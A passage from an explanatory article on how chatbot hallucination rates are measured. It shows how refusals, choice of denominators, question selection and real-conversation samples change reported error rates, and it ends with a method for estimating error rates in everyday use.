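Penalising wrong answers makes guessing less attractive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *p* points. A model with a probability *q* of being right can expect to score *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) by answering, so answering pays only if:

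*q* > *p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always gives a model a higher expected score than not answering. With a penalty of 1 point, which Jackson and colleagues use, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 9 points, it should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so a hospital might choose a much higher one than the maker of a quiz app would.

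Refusals also change the hallucination rate, because researchers can divide the number of wrong answers by at least three different totals. The table shows the rate for each total, calculated from Wei and colleagues' results on SimpleQA.

| Model | Refused | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions it answered | Wrong, out of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9% | 48% | 53% | 84% |
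| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 61% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35% | 36% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 20% | 79% | 21% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, has the lowest error rate in the first and last columns and the highest in the middle one. It refused most questions, so it gave few wrong answers, but nearly four out of five answers it did give were wrong. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the middle rate. The last column shows how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't give the right one.

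Jackson and colleagues use "hallucination rate" to mean the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In their test, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It was therefore wrong on 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all the questions. A reader could easily misread the rate as meaning that four out of five of its answers were false.

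Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 26%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining questions, or 22% of all questions. Leaving out partly correct answers, which the published percentages don't separate, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku's hallucination rate makes it look far more reliable than GPT-5 because it refused much more often, even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

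Under this definition, each model's rate also covers a different set of questions. GPT-5's rate is based on the 61% of questions it couldn't answer correctly, and Haiku's on 84%. A model that knows more is left with harder questions, so the rates can't be compared as if both models had taken the same test. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of reliable and unreliable models may not apply to questions of a different difficulty.

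Refusals can even change whether chatbots seem to be getting better or worse. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. But over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
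|---|---|---|
| False answers, out of all prompts | 18% | 35% |
| False answers, out of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |
| False answers and refusals, out of all prompts | 49% | 35% |
| False claims debunked, out of all prompts | 51% | 65% |

The first row supports NewsGuard's headline. The last two show an improvement, and NewsGuard has also used the combined measure in the third row. Its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) added 20% false claims and 5% refusals to get a "fail rate" of 25%, down from 40% the month before. Such a large drop in a month is probably partly due to the small set of claims in each audit, so the yearly comparison is also less certain than it looks.

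How refusals are counted matters much less when they are rare. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals, technical errors and answers cut off by a length limit as failures. These made up only about 5% of failures. When the researchers counted them as correct, just three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking.

### Removing ambiguous questions

Benchmark designers usually try to remove questions with more than one defensible answer. Kelly and colleagues grouped each question with its variants and discarded 115 of the 251 groups that had passed a test with human volunteers. The reasons included ambiguity, wrong stored answers and variants that had changed the task. Jackson and colleagues use software to rewrite or remove unclear questions. It turned "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a 2020 case from a particular court, and dropped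 a question about how much copper a mine would produce at a certain price.

Removing such questions usually lowers the error rate. Part of the drop is a valid correction, because some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the benchmark. The rest occurs because the test becomes easier than real use. Similarly, the crowds in Allen and colleagues' study did better on articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous.

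The choice of questions may also change how chatbots rank. When a question is ambiguous, a good chatbot might ask which case or year the user means, whereas a worse one might guess. A test with only clear questions gives the first chatbot no credit for asking.

Selecting questions that models fail also raises the share of questions whose stored answer is wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidate questions have a wrong stored answer, and a model answers 90% of the other 9,800 correctly. It will be marked wrong on 980 of those and on nearly all of the 200. If the designer keeps only these failures, the share with a wrong stored answer rises from 2% to about 17%.

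Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately difficult test of expert knowledge, has a similar share of bad answers in at least one subject. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, of 99 physics questions closely reviewed from the test, 16 had a stored answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

### Samples of real conversations

The most direct way to get the weights right is to take a random sample of what people actually ask. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-5 by testing it on typical ChatGPT prompts. Common kinds of question then count for more than rare ones, and nobody has to estimate their shares. The results for GPT-5 show how much the choice of questions and denominators matters:

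| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT prompts | Wrong claims, out of all claims | 4.5% |
| Stanford's ordinary news questions | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Between 4% and 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers, out of all questions | 49% |
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers, out of questions it didn't get right | 81% |
| Stanford's questions with a false detail | Answers that weren't correct, out of all questions | 81% |

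Some of the differences have other causes. For example, OpenAI let the model search the web, while Jackson and colleagues didn't. The two 81% figures match by coincidence. GPT-5 is now an old model, but a newer model's rates could vary just as widely.

A sample of real conversations represents one product at one time, so OpenAI's result may not apply to a law firm whose lawyers ask about obscure cases. People may also stop asking questions that a chatbot has answered badly, which would make it look more accurate than if they asked everything they wanted to know. Testing each company's model on its own users' prompts can also make rankings less reliable, because the models answer different questions.

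Outsiders can't easily repeat such a test either, because the conversations are private. They have to trust the company's sampling and its automated grader.

A company can also collect conversations in which users reported a mistake. This is an easy way to find errors that bother people, but it greatly exaggerates how common they are, because satisfied users rarely report anything. The resulting test also favours a new model over the one that made the mistakes.

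Suppose a company collects 100 prompts on which its old model gave a wrong answer. Chatbots' answers vary, so the old model might get 40 of them right on a second try. A new model that is no better would also get about 40 right, and the company could announce that the new model makes 40% fewer mistakes on these prompts. The company could detect this by running the old model again, but the sample would still include too many prompts that the old model consistently gets wrong and leave out those that only the new model gets wrong.

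### Three figures that answer different questions

In May 2026, a WIRED essay about fact-checkers quoted three figures for how often AI gets things wrong: a third, 45%, and more than 60%. The figures come from studies that gave chatbots different tasks and counted different faults, so they aren't estimates of the same thing.

The "third" appears to come from NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, in which chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers. All the prompts were about known falsehoods, and most were leading or malign.

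The Tom's Guide headline *45% of AI-generated news is wrong, new study warns* is misleading. The 45% matches the figure in the EBU and BBC study for answers with a significant problem of any kind, including poor sourcing. Only 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy.

The figure of more than 60% comes from a test of whether chatbots can identify the source of a text. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search tools on excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. The tools had to name each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article within the first three results.

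ChatGPT Search was completely right on 28% of the excerpts and completely wrong on 57%, while Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). These failures are serious for publishers who want credit for their work and for readers who want to check a source. But a chatbot could identify none of the excerpts and still answer most questions about the news correctly.

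The 20% figure is therefore the most relevant for someone who wants to know how often a chatbot misstates the news, though even it dates from mid-2025.

### What hard questions are good for

There is still a strong case for hard questions, because researchers can detect differences between models by grading fewer answers. If two good models get 1% and 2% of ordinary questions wrong, a researcher needs to grade about 2,300 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they get 20% and 40% of hard questions wrong, about 80 answers from each are enough. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, and assuming one claim per answer, grading each model would cost roughly $17,000 with the ordinary questions and $600 with the hard ones.

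Testing with hard questions also reveals more mistakes for the same amount of work. In the example at the start of this section, it would take 1,000 everyday questions to get 29 wrong answers, but only 145 hard ones. A developer who wants to find and fix mistakes has little reason to care that the hard questions are unrepresentative.

Researchers can also tell good models apart by testing their consistency. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each model and used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer a question and its three variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure. That measure is useful to someone who plans to run the same task thousands of times without supervision, but the single-try score is more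 relevant to someone who asks a question once.

Buyers can use a test of hard questions to choose a model for the same kind of question, and developers can use it to check whether a new version has improved on that kind. But the results aren't enough to establish how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use, or whether one chatbot is more reliable than another there.

To estimate the rate in everyday use, researchers would need to:

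1. Sort a random sample of real questions into kinds and work out each kind's share.
2. Choose questions of each kind at random, whether or not a model has failed them.
3. Test the product that people actually use, with the same version and the same access to the web.
4. Treat refusals the same way for every kind, and then apply the weighted average.

The second step rules out simply reusing most hard benchmarks. Suppose hard questions make up 10% of use. A designer writes 1,000 of them, keeps the 200 that an older model failed, and finds that a new model fails 80 of those, or 40%. If the new model can answer all 800 discarded questions, it fails only 8% of the original 1,000, so hard questions add 0.8 percentage points to its overall error rate. Multiplying the benchmark's 40% by 10% would wrongly give four points.

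The error rate on easy questions also needs careful measurement. When easy questions make up 90% of use, misestimating their error rate by one percentage point changes the estimated overall rate by 0.9 points, while the same mistake on hard questions changes it by only 0.1. In the opening example, with 1,000 answers to grade, the overall estimate would be most precise if about 690 of them were answers to easy questions.

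An automated grader's false alarms also matter most on easy questions. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, the overall hallucination rate in the opening example will rise from 2.9% to about 3.9%, and most of that increase will come from these questions.
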